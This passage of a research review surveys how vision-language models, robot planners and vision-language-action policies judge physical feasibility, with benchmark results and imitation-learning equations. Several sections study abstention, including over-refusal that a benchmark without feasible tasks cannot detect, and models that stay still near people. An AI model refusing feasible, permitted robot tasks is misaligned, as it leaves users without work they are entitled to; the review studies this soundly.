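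Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored 69.04%, against 86% for a group of seven graduate students. Its shortfall came entirely from the visual questions, where it scored 60% and the students 85%. On the other senses it scored 92%, slightly above the students' 88%. Many of the visual questions are about what happens to a shape when someone folds or turns it, such as which way the opening of a "7" faces after a 45-degree turn. The models could report that a pineapple is rough, but they had trouble working out the result of a movement, which a robot's planner has to do constantly.

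These models date from 2024 or earlier. Because the questions contained no pictures, the study tests whether image training improved the models' general knowledge, but not whether seeing a kitchen helps a model judge it better, which is the main reason to give a robot's planner a camera.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-Mini on questions from their benchmark, and its score rose from 58.21% to 79.29%. The same training did not noticeably improve the Qwen2 models. Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o-Mini far more than images had helped the models in the four pairs, but training on one benchmark's style of question may not carry over to other tests.

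### Judging physical events in video

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, showed 16 VLMs real and AI-generated videos and asked them to rate the physical plausibility of each from 1 to 5. They compared the models' ratings with human ratings of the generated videos and a score of 5 for every real one. The rank correlation was 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 0.33 and 0.45, so VLMs are improving quickly at this task.

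Several other models gave nearly the same rating to everything. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 tended to give both real and generated videos the top score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest. A model that gives every video a 5, whatever it shows, will look accurate on the real ones. Its ratings would be useless as a reward, because a robot can't learn which attempts were better if they all get the same score.

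The models also struggled to say which of two videos was more plausible. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest at 59%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57% and GPT-6 Sol scored 54%. When both videos were real, the models tended to pick one instead of calling them equal. A robot's reward model often has to compare attempts that are equally realistic, so a preference for one of them would be noise.

Judging whether a video is plausible is different from judging whether an action is feasible for a robot. Peng and colleagues come closer to testing feasibility by showing a model only the start of a video and asking it to choose what happens next. Some of the options differ only in degree, such as whether an object stops before a line or exactly on it. Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 58.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 46.7%. Both did much better, at about 77%, when asked to explain what caused an event they had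 been shown in full.

A related task changes a condition, for example by replacing an icy surface with cobbles, and asks what would happen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.6% and GPT-6 Sol 44.5%. These scores deserve less weight because no camera recorded the altered event, so Peng and colleagues used a ranking of candidate answers, followed by human checks, to decide which was correct.

The result on uncertainty may be the most worrying for feasibility. Some questions ask about a quantity that the video does not reveal, such as friction, or about an outcome that nobody could determine from it. GPT-5.2 correctly recognised such questions 76% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 60% and Claude Opus 5.5 57%, so newer models are not reliably better at recognising what a video leaves out. For the closed box, the right answer is 0.5 or a request to open it, and a model that treats the weight as visible will give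 neither. Models also did poorly at estimating relative size, which matters for whether one thing fits into another, and none exceeded 43.3%.

### Training on questions about a robot's work

Embodied-reasoning training teaches a VLM to answer the questions that come up while a robot works. Google DeepMind released one such model, ER 2, in July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and trained on Flash's data plus datasets of embodied-reasoning tasks. ER 2 produces text, not movement. It plans the steps, passes each one to a VLA or another controller, and uses the video to decide when to start the next.

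Pointing, or marking places in an image, is one of the basic skills. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes how an earlier model in the series uses points to count objects, choose where to grasp, and carry out requests such as marking every object small enough to fit inside a blue cup. That last request is a feasibility question about size. ER 1.6 can also use points as intermediate steps in a calculation. To read a pressure gauge, it zooms in, marks the relevant points and runs code to work out proportions. This procedure raised its success rate at reading instruments from 86% to 93%, so some errors came from details that were visible but small.

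Other skills concern time. In progress classification, the model assigns each frame of a video to one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 57.4% accuracy for ER 2, compared with 20% for random guessing. This measure treats all mistakes alike, so placing a task that is 39% complete in the 40–60% level counts the same as placing a half-finished task in the 80–100% level. In moment finding, the model identifies the frame in which something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were 0.96 seconds from the right moment on average. That is close enough for reviewing a recording, but a delay of that length while pouring could let the cup overflow.

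Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the figures from Google's charts, which compare ER 2 with general models of the time:

| Test (% correct) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success detection from images | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 87.7 |
| Success detection from video | 81.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| Progress classification | 37.1 | 46.2 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
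| Questions about space and scenes (ERQA) | 67.2 | 43.2 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

ER 2 scored 13.5 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on progress and between 4 and 7 points higher on the other tests. These gaps are only a rough estimate of what the extra training adds, because ER 2 was built from the 3.5 version. If 3.6 Flash is the stronger of the two general models, the training added more than the table shows. Google also chose the tests, and they closely match what it trained the model to do. Claude Opus 5 came within 1.4 points of ER 2 at detecting success from video, and Google's charts show no such specialisation for it, so general training already covers much of that skill.

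### What the ER models know about a robot's limits

Every test in the table except ERQA concerns an attempt that is under way or finished. Google has a separate benchmark for judgments made beforehand, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) introduces in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether a model can predict if a task is possible, ask a person for help when it is unsure, and refuse to send an unsafe command to a VLA. The launch posts and model card give no score for it and refer readers to a separate safety report, so the published headline figures show how well ER 2 recognises success but not how well it predicts success before an attempt.

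Google's results on safety instructions offer some indirect evidence. In these tests, the prompt states a limit, such as not picking up anything heavier than 20 kg, and the model indicates which objects the robot may handle. This requires the model to estimate weight from appearance. By Utomo's figures, ER 1.6 followed the instructions 47.2% of the time and ER 2 97.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9%, so here too a general model did nearly as well. The results suggest that current models can apply a robot's limits when someone states them, but they don't show whether a model would consider the limits unprompted. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues ask the wider question of whether models understand that a box may be too heavy to lift.

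Unlike a payload limit, a policy's skill can't be given as one number, because it varies from task to task. Google's own robot results, which Utomo also lists, include a robot hand that succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Someone looking at the hand, bulb and lamp might guess that screwing in is harder, since the threads have to line up, but could hardly guess the two rates. ER 2 has the same difficulty, because its developers designed it to work with any VLA, and its training can't have taught it the success rates of whichever one a customer connects.

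ER 2's results as a planner also depended on who or what carried out the steps. It scored 74.0% when a person operated the robot by remote control, 60.0% when a VLA controlled a real robot, and 42.9% when a VLA controlled a simulated one. If the tasks were comparable, much of the difference comes from the robot's body (e) and its policy (π). A person can recover from a bad grasp or work out what a vague instruction meant, so a plan that is feasible with a person at the controls may be infeasible for the robot alone, even in the same room.

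### Instructions that a robot should decline

Google has presented this training as a way to make models more willing to refuse impossible tasks. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes that model as better at recognising and refusing plans that exceed limits such as a robot's payload. RoboAbstention, a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, tests the next model in the series, ER 1.6, on a much wider range of unsuitable instructions. It contains 6,069 such instructions, each paired with a photograph, in eight categories.

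| Category | Example | Instructions | Declined by ER 1.6 | Declined by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Fetch a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 31.7% | 75.2% |
| Ambiguous object | Move "the block" when there are several | 420 | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Personal preference | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 60.3% | 31.8% |
| Too little information | Move "that" over "there" | 1,246 | 2.6% | 20.5% |
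| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard in a cup | 50 | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| Missing capability | Check whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 19.6% | 44.8% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 7.0% | 28.5% |
| All | | 6,069 | 16.5% | 39.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often of the six main models tested. ER 1.6, the only one built for robots, declined less than half as often. Embodied-reasoning training may have made ER 1.6 more likely to act, since most questions about robot tasks presumably have answers that involve doing something. But the two models differ in other ways, so a fair test would compare ER 1.6 with the general model it was built on.

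Most of the benchmark concerns what the user means, not what the robot can do. Yeke and colleagues had a model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type, and the largest group, with 964 cases, was ambiguous requests where GPT-5.4 simply picked one of the possible targets. That would be a serious mistake with two medicine bottles and a harmless one with two identical wooden blocks, but neither case is much evidence about feasibility.

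Only the 50 physically impossible instructions, 0.8% of the total, test feasibility directly. To create them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the objects and containers in each photograph into five size classes, and a program then looked for objects in a larger class than the container. The program left out anything that seemed to weigh more than about 10 kg. The instructions therefore test only whether things fit, which models can learn fairly well from text, and not weight, grip or reach. The size classes can also be wrong about fit, since a large towel may go into a small drawer when folded.

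The missing-capability category is larger and does concern the robot's body. The benchmark assumes a robot with only a camera and a gripper, so a model should decline requests to smell an orange or report whether an object is soft. Squeezing the object to find out counts as a failure. That is correct for the assumed robot but would be wrong for one whose gripper measures force. Feasibility depends on e here too, and a model trained on data from many robots may answer for the wrong one.

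### More reasoning and different prompts

Users can set how much many recent models reason before answering. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini declined less often at medium and high reasoning effort. Its overall rate of declining was 14.2% with no reasoning, 14.8% with low effort, 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help a model construct a workaround instead of detecting that it should stop.

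Between no reasoning and high effort, the number of declined instructions fell by 267, with a net 260 of these coming from instructions with a missing object or too little information. But on physically impossible instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini declined 0, 2, 2 and 4 out of 50 as effort increased. Those numbers are too small to establish an improvement, but they don't support the idea that reasoning makes a model worse at recognising the impossible.

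Reasoning helped software agents, which work with files and programs instead of objects. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that were missing something essential to completing them. Turning on reasoning consistently improved the detection of infeasible tasks and led agents to stop earlier. This may be because a software agent can check whether a file exists, while a VLM given a single photograph can't gather more information.

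The wording of the prompt mattered far more than reasoning effort. RoboAbstention's default prompt instructs the model to act as a robot attempting the task and does not mention declining. ER 1.6 rose from 18.2% to 93.6% after Yeke and colleagues added a policy on when to decline and some worked examples. Either addition alone produced most of that gain, with 90.8% for the policy and 90.5% for the examples. GPT-5.4 Mini gained more from the policy (88.3%) than from the examples (76.0%).

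With both additions, ER 1.6 declined every physically impossible instruction in the sample of 1,000. It seems the model could tell what fits into what even without the additions, as the pointing request about the blue cup also suggests. But if the sample was representative, it contained only about eight physically impossible instructions. The worked examples also include a chair that won't fit inside a mug, which is very similar to a keyboard that won't fit in a cup.

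### The missing feasible tasks

A high abstention rate on RoboAbstention could still reflect a general reluctance to act, because the benchmark has no feasible instructions. Suppose two models each decline 94 of 100 impossible tasks. If one also declines 5 of 100 feasible tasks and the other declines 90, only the first reliably distinguishes feasible tasks from impossible ones. The prompts include a feasible example, a blue sponge within easy reach, which may reduce over-refusal, but the reported rates can't show whether it did.

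*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this problem in tests of software agents by using solvable versions of the blocked tasks as controls. For example, an agent asked to recover eleven records should report the problem if only five ever existed, but go ahead if all eleven are there. Tuning an agent's surrounding software only on blocked tasks could make the agent less useful on solvable ones. The paper also reports that, before any such tuning, a baseline agent identified what was blocking it in 54 of 64 tasks but met the paper's strict standard for responding to the problem in only 26. A robot's planner could likewise detect that the cup is too small and still send the command.

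Current models sometimes fail to act on a physical robot when a person is nearby. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people in simulation. On a real robot, these two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely completed either of two such tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and passing someone a small knife. Many trials never got as far as the required movement. Caution is reasonable with a cleaver, and some models may have been unable rather than unwilling to do the task. Either way, a robot that stays still fails these two tasks but would get credit on RoboAbstention.

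## What vision-language-action models learn from imitating robots

An embodied-reasoning model can generate the instruction "pick up the sponge", but another system has to move the arm. In many current robots, that system is a vision-language-action model (VLA). VLAs learn from recordings of robots at work, which provide information about arms and grippers that web pages and captions mostly lack. How much of this information they learn depends on what the recordings contain and on the training objective.

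### From a VLM to a robot policy

Engineers start from a pretrained VLM so that the policy doesn't have to learn what a sponge looks like from robot data alone. They then record demonstrations, often by having people control robots remotely. Each recording contains the instruction, the camera images and the robot's movement at every step. In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their main model on 913,000 such recordings.

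Next, the engineers train the network to reproduce the recorded movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the trained network as a policy that predicts a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, from the instruction and recent observations. The observations typically include images from several cameras and the positions of the robot's joints.

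Some VLAs, such as the open-source OpenVLA, produce actions the same way they produce words. Suppose one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm to the left or right. Dividing that 10 cm range into 256 equal bins gives steps of about 0.4 mm, and each bin replaces one entry in the model's vocabulary. The model can then output a movement as a string of tokens.

Other VLAs have a separate action network, often called an action expert, which reads the VLM's internal states and outputs continuous numbers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vlaser*, trained theirs by a method called flow matching. They mixed each demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε,

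A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network learns which way to shift the mixture to get from the noise to A. When the robot runs, the network starts from noise and arrives at a movement after ten small shifts.

### What the imitation objective rewards

Both designs learn by imitation. Let D be the set of recordings, o an observation, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The standard objective is to minimise

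L(θ) = −average over D of log π_θ(a | o, ℓ),

where π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to the demonstrated action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, used a simpler version of the same idea. They added the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements to a penalty for getting the gripper's state, open or closed, wrong.

Neither formula has a term for whether the robot succeeded. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 cm towards a mug, predictions of 9 cm and 11 cm have the same squared error, even though the first might allow a good grip and the second might knock the mug over.

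The imitation objective also doesn't distinguish untried actions that would work from those that would fail. Suppose every demonstrator picks up a mug by its handle. Gripping the rim might work just as well, or the mug might slip every time. The recordings would be the same in both cases, so training would produce the same policy, even though the feasibility of gripping the rim is close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The probability a VLA assigns to an action therefore measures plausibility, and it doesn't estimate feasibility unless training also includes something that depends on failure.

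Dataset builders often discard failed attempts, which would show a model what doesn't work. For *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) generated about 35,000 recordings of a simulated arm throwing objects at targets beyond its reach. After a miss, their program adjusted the aim and tried again, and it saved only the successful throws.

Successful demonstrations still provide indirect evidence of what is feasible. Operators avoid movements they expect to fail, so a movement that closely resembles many demonstrations will usually work in a similar scene. A network may also learn something about success without being rewarded for it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) cites earlier work that found signals resembling a value function inside VLAs.

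### The benefit of starting from a VLM

Policies imitate much better after pretraining on images and text. For VLM4VLA, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained each of three networks twice on the same robot data, starting once from a pretrained VLM and once from random weights. On the Calvin test, policies attempt chains of five tasks in a simulated scene whose colours differ from those in training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed an average of 3.86 tasks per chain with pretraining and 1.38 without. On SimplerEnv, where policies learn from recordings of real robots and then act in simulation, its success rate fell from 48% to 16% without pretraining. Performance also fell similarly for the other two networks.

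VLAs can also cope with many changes to a scene. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares several policies on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the simulated tabletop tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO. The policies were trained only on the original tasks. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 85.5% of the altered tasks, including 96% of those with new lighting or backgrounds. It did worse when the camera moved (72%) or the robot started in a different position (76%). The paper's own model, ERVLA, succeeded in 86.9% of the altered tasks. On another benchmark, VLABench, ERVLA succeeded in 70% of tasks like those in training and 47% of tasks with new categories of object.

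On real robots, π0.5 and ERVLA both succeeded in over 95% of simple trials of putting objects into drawers and clearing rubbish from a table. With distracting objects nearby, both fell to about 45%. With indirect instructions, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", π0.5 succeeded in 31% of trials and ERVLA in 42%.

New lighting changes how a mug looks but not how hard the robot must grip it. These results are good evidence that VLAs can recognise objects and repeat familiar movements in new surroundings, but they provide much less evidence about objects that need to be handled differently.

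### Which VLM skills improve control

If a VLM's knowledge carried over fully into action, better VLMs would make better robot policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in VLM4VLA by converting nine open VLMs into VLAs. They gave each VLM the same simple action network, which added less than 1% to its parameters, and then compared the policies' performance with the VLMs' scores on general question-answering tests.

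On Calvin, better VLMs tended to make better policies, with a correlation of 0.84. On SimplerEnv the correlation was −0.36, and on the longest LIBERO tasks it was −0.19. With only nine models, these two negative correlations are too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, did worst on Calvin but best on SimplerEnv. The VLM scores are only roughly comparable because Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models took fewer of the tests, and Zhang and colleagues lowered those three models' scores to compensate.

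Extra training on embodied skills did not help either. One dataset improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B's pointing by about 20%, and another, which included questions about whether a robot had succeeded, improved its score on that dataset's own test by 60%. Yet VLAs built on these two improved models completed 3.78 and 3.76 tasks per chain on Calvin, slightly fewer than the 3.86 completed by a VLA built on the original. All seven kinds of extra training reduced the number of tasks completed per chain, by between 0.01 and 0.18. Learning to recognise success may therefore make a VLM better at judging robots without making it a better basis for controlling them.

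In the Vlaser experiments, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the source of the training questions mattered. They compared policies built on InternVL3-2B with and without extra training, which used either general embodied-reasoning data or questions about the same robots and scenes as the control tests.

| Extra training before the demonstrations | WidowX arm | Google robot | Two-armed robot |
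|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| General embodied reasoning | 43.2% | 68.7% | 54.5% |
| Questions about the test robots and scenes | 65.1% | 76.2% | 67.5% |

Vlaser's full training set tripled the model's average score on embodied-reasoning tests, from 15.2 to 45.3, but the general part of the set made little difference to control. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains in the last row mainly to the model's familiarity with what the robot's cameras see. That may not be the whole explanation, because one of the datasets in VLM4VLA also contained questions about images from the robot data, including Calvin's own training scenes, and training on it made control on Calvin slightly worse.

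The content of the extra training may also matter. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* had policies write out reasoning before acting and varied what that reasoning described. The starting success rate on VLABench was 19.0%. Stating the goal lowered it by 1.2 points, while describing how the gripper should move raised it by 4.1 points and tracing the gripper's path through the image raised it by 4.8. With this kind of reasoning, stronger VLMs more consistently produced stronger policies.

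Zhang, Chen and colleagues identify the vision module as the main bottleneck. When they kept the image encoder fixed during robot training, success on SimplerEnv fell from 48% to 24% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 55% to 13% for PaliGemma. Keeping the word embeddings, the first layer of the language model, fixed made almost no difference. But the rest of the language model could still adapt, so the comparison does not show that language matters little.

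They also checked whether the encoder needed to adapt only because simulated images look unusual. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then froze its encoder for the final robot training. Success was 45.7% when the encoder could change during the first stage and 28.0% when it was frozen in both stages, about the same as with no first stage (27.6%). The encoder therefore had to learn something from real images that ordinary VLM training had not taught it, possibly something as simple as the exact position of a gripper relative to a handle, which captions rarely mention.

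### What action training can erase

Robot training can also damage what the VLM already knew. To measure this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a test called GrinningFace, in which a robot has to place a cube on one of three emoji cards. Emojis are common on the internet but rare in robot data, so choosing the right card depends mostly on knowledge from the VLM. Success splits into two parts:

overall success = execution × recognition.

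Execution is the share of trials in which the robot reaches any card, and recognition is the share of those trials in which it chooses the right card.

On a real robot, the task was to touch the correct emoji card. The standard VLA reached a card in all 30 trials but chose the correct one in only 11, when guessing would have given about 10. The original VLM could identify 89% of the same emojis. The policy had learned to move well, but the VLM's knowledge of the emojis no longer guided which card it chose.

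*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even larger loss. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after the model was trained on robot data. Random answers would score far higher, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to see the objects. *LangForce* (2026) describes a standard VLA that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even without images.

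For feasibility, this means that a VLM's ability to tell that a keyboard won't fit in a cup may not survive its conversion into a VLA. Researchers have tried several ways to preserve such abilities:

- **Co-training** mixes questions about images with the robot data. In GrinningFace, it raised correct choices to 26 out of 30, but the questions were about emojis printed on cards in the same kind of scene. Questions about the original emoji symbols did not help. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mix of general questions and robot data failed to prevent the loss.
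- **Freezing the VLM** leaves its weights unchanged and trains only added parts. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2-VLA*, tested this on instructions reworded with synonyms. Their policy succeeded in 66% of trials, against 20% for OpenVLA. But in simulation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that policies built this way needed about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the standard VLA.
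- **Writing actions as language** makes the robot data resemble what the VLM already knows. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that small added weights are then enough for control, and that the model keeps its core abilities.
- **Merging parameters** combines a finished VLA with the VLM. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) uses this to restore lost abilities without further training. Since the original VLM's weights go back into the mixture, the recovery doesn't show that the VLA had kept the knowledge.

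### What success rates cannot show

In *Position*, Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary success rates cannot show whether a VLA reasons about physics at all. They divide what a policy needs into semantic information z_sem, such as what the objects are and what the instruction means, and physical information z_phys, such as mass, friction and how surfaces touch. In their view, work on VLAs relies on an unstated "semantic sufficiency assumption":

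π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem).

If a full box needs a firmer grip than an empty one that looks the same, it can't be right that knowing objects' physical properties would hardly change what a policy does once it knows what the objects are and what the user wants.

Chen and colleagues describe three questions that success rates leave open. The first is why a robot succeeded. It may have understood the instruction, adapted to the physical conditions, or faced a test that resembled its training. The second is where the ability came from. Researchers usually call an object new if it is missing from the robot data, but the VLM may have seen thousands of pictures of it. The third is what happens inside the model during training. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that the robot should carry out, so they can't show whether the VLM can still recognise an impossible task.

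GrinningFace partly solves the first two problems by separating recognition from movement and using symbols that rarely appear in robot data. But its physical task is always easy, so it barely tests physical reasoning. Chen and colleagues propose changing one factor at a time. Researchers would test semantic ability by changing the wording or the objects' identity while keeping the physical conditions fixed. They would test physical ability by keeping the instruction and type of object fixed and changing the weight, surface or position so that success requires a different movement. An instruction such as "pick up the heavier cup" can test both, if researchers record separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it lifted the cup.

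Xu ran an experiment close to the physical test. In 23 LIBERO tasks, Xu gave containers such as mugs and pots the weight of realistic contents without changing their shape. One mug went from 16.5 g to 186.1 g. Either the instruction or the image indicated that the container was full. Most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier objects as before, and their success rates fell. Three did change their movements, but in response to the new words or pixels, not the weight itself. None lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do.

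The policies might not lift a full mug differently because their training contained no full mugs. LIBERO calculates each object's weight from its size, using one density for everything, so the policies had no demonstrations from which to learn a different lift. The result still counts against the hope that a VLM's general knowledge that full pots are heavy will by itself produce suitable movements.

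PhyDEX also varies physical properties separately from appearance. Objects that look the same can differ fourfold in mass, and the robot must throw them accurately. Three VLAs succeeded in 0.2%, 0.9% and 2.4% of trials. Most trials failed before the throw, because the robots grasped the object in only 21% of them. Of the throws that took place, 5.6% succeeded. Giving the policies each object's true physical properties roughly doubled their success in the easiest setting, so missing information was part of the problem. Scene variety also contributed. ForceVLA, which has a force sensor, averaged 35.3% success on fixed single targets with the benchmark's diversity setting at zero, compared with 3.3% at full diversity.

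### How much appearance reveals about physics

Chen and colleagues intend their claim about static images to apply to models and training sets of any size, because images and captions don't show the consequences of actions. They define z_phys as properties that such data cannot reveal, so the claim is true almost by definition. It would be more useful to know how much images and captions can reveal about an object's mass or friction.

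The variation in mass m across a set of objects divides into two parts:

Var(m) = Var(E[m | image]) + E[Var(m | image)].

An ideal observer could predict part of the variation in mass from the image. The rest is variation among objects that look the same, and no amount of training on images can remove it. Suppose half the objects are ceramic mugs averaging 350 g, with a standard deviation of 50 g, and half are paper cups averaging 10 g, with a standard deviation of 2 g. The predictable part is 28,900 g² and the rest is 1,252 g², so appearance accounts for about 96% of the variation. For closed boxes with unknown contents, it might account for very little.

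Chen and colleagues are therefore right about the second part, but a model can encode a lot about mass without being able to determine it exactly. Xu's study provides some evidence of this. It used GPT-4.1 to label objects by weight, giving it the names of two objects at a time and having it pick the heavier one. Its answers agreed with measured weights, where those were available, about 84% of the time, although it had seen only the names.

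The VLAs themselves retained less. Xu trained simple classifiers to predict which of two objects was heavier from the internal activations of seven VLAs. Using the activations for the object's name, the classifiers were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also predicted friction better than chance. Robot training lowered accuracy for mass by 8 points from the original VLMs' level in the activations for the object's name, but raised it by 8 points in those for the main camera image. These tests used each object's typical weight, so they show whether a model represents mugs as heavier than sponges, but not whether it can tell a full mug from an empty one.

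Typical values are sometimes enough to act on. *SIMPACT* (2025) uses a VLM to estimate physical properties from images, then tries out actions in a simulator. In a task that required pushing an object without toppling it, ten mass estimates all fell between 1.0 and 1.05 kg, and the friction estimates fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Agreement between estimates doesn't prove they are accurate, but the simulated push failed only at friction values well outside that range. A task with less room for error, such as throwing, would need better estimates. Adding touch can improve them. *ViTacPhys* (2026) combines vision with touch and reports 87.5% accuracy for mass and 97.5% for friction on new objects from familiar categories.

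### When the instruction can't be carried out

The third level in Chen and colleagues' argument concerns impossible instructions. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs on these. They changed the instructions in LIBERO tasks so that each one contradicted itself, named something that wasn't there, misdescribed the layout, or asked for something physically impossible. They left the scene unchanged and also ran each model on the original, valid instruction from the same starting state.

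The table shows results for physically impossible instructions. The approach column shows how far the gripper moved towards the original object, as a percentage of its approach in the valid run. In the last column, 100% would mean the robot stopped moving.

| Model | Success with the valid instruction | Completed the original task anyway | Approach to the original object | Reduction in movement |
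|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.0% | 16.5% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 20.8% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 49.4% | 81.5% | 8.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 81.5% | 12.1% |
| UniVLA | 87.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% | 8.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 98.9% | 55.2% | 81.0% | 16.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.2% | 59.0% | 77.2% | 9.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.5% | 68.0% | 86.3% | 5.8% |

In about half of these runs, the robot carried out the original task even though the instruction now called for something else. A likely explanation, from *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), is that imitation training can teach a policy to choose actions mainly from the image and ignore the instruction. If each scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, the policy can predict the movement from the image alone. The policies in ConflictVLA-Bench may therefore have failed to register the impossible request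 rather than misjudged it.

When the robot failed to complete the original task, it had often still attempted it. Hou and colleagues looked at pairs in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one, across all four types of conflict. Depending on the model, the gripper still made an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, and movement fell by an average of only 13% to 37%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence". Behaviour varied widely between runs, so the pattern doesn't describe every failure, but it shows why a failed task is poor evidence of refusal.

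A robot that stays still has not necessarily refused. It may have failed to find the object, or the instruction may have been unlike anything in its training. Hou and colleagues therefore require evidence that the model can do the valid task and that it suppresses its usual behaviour in several ways at once. Testing a feasible instruction in equally unfamiliar words would also help. OpenVLA's completion rate fell by 56 points under conflicting instructions, but in tests by Xiao and colleagues, the model lost 65 points when given synonyms alone. The two experiments trained and tested it differently, but much of its apparent sensitivity to conflicts could be sensitivity to wording.

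Hou and colleagues also told the models to check the instruction and not to act if they found a conflict. A similar prompt had made VLMs decline instructions far more often in RoboAbstention. In this test, the prompt reduced π0-FAST's completion of the original task under conflict by 21 points, but it also reduced success on valid tasks by 39 points. For OpenVLA, the reductions were 5 and 20 points. No model improved on every measure of behaviour.

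Imitation gives vision-language-action models (VLAs) few examples of a robot staying still because a request is impossible, since demonstrations normally show someone doing the task. Most VLAs also cannot explain why they have stopped. Hou and colleagues cite one earlier project that trained a VLA to detect false premises and reply with a correction before moving, which makes a refusal much easier to distinguish from a failure.

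## How video world models judge an action by predicting its outcome

The imitation objective rewards a policy for copying a demonstrator's actions and has no term for their outcomes. A video world model learns to predict what happens next, given the current scene and usually an action. In principle, a robot could use such a model to judge an action before trying it, by predicting the outcome and checking whether it matches the goal. The training videos need no labels, because their later frames show what followed the earlier ones.

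### The case for learning by prediction

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that machines should learn to understand the world and act in it largely by observation. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, puts this idea into practice. It cites theories that people plan by using an internal model of the world to predict the effects of their actions. Recordings of robots are scarce, but internet video is plentiful and shows how one state of the world leads to another, although it doesn't record anyone's motor commands.

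LeCun's approach predicts a learned numerical summary of the future, called a representation, instead of its pixels. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model trained to predict pixels has to account for the grass, while a model that predicts representations can leave it out and keep the path of a ball rolling across it. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about people, who anticipate a cup's weight before reaching for it but rarely picture the result in detail.

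In *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA argues for generating the video itself. It says that understanding and generation depend on each other, since understanding a scene includes working out how it will change and what an action would do to it. It also notes that training robots in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and hopes that generated worlds can take over some of that training. Another advantage is that people can watch generated video, and a policy built for camera images can act inside it.

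Planning by prediction is older than either approach. Wang and colleagues trace it from Deep Visual Foresight, which predicted future pixels from a robot's actions, to PlaNet, which predicted compact internal states. MuZero searched through possible actions using a learned model that did not reconstruct what the agent would see.

### From a prediction to a choice of action

The planning procedure has five steps:

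1. Encode the current camera image as a representation.
2. Propose a candidate action or a short sequence of actions.
3. Predict the future that would follow.
4. Score that future against the goal.
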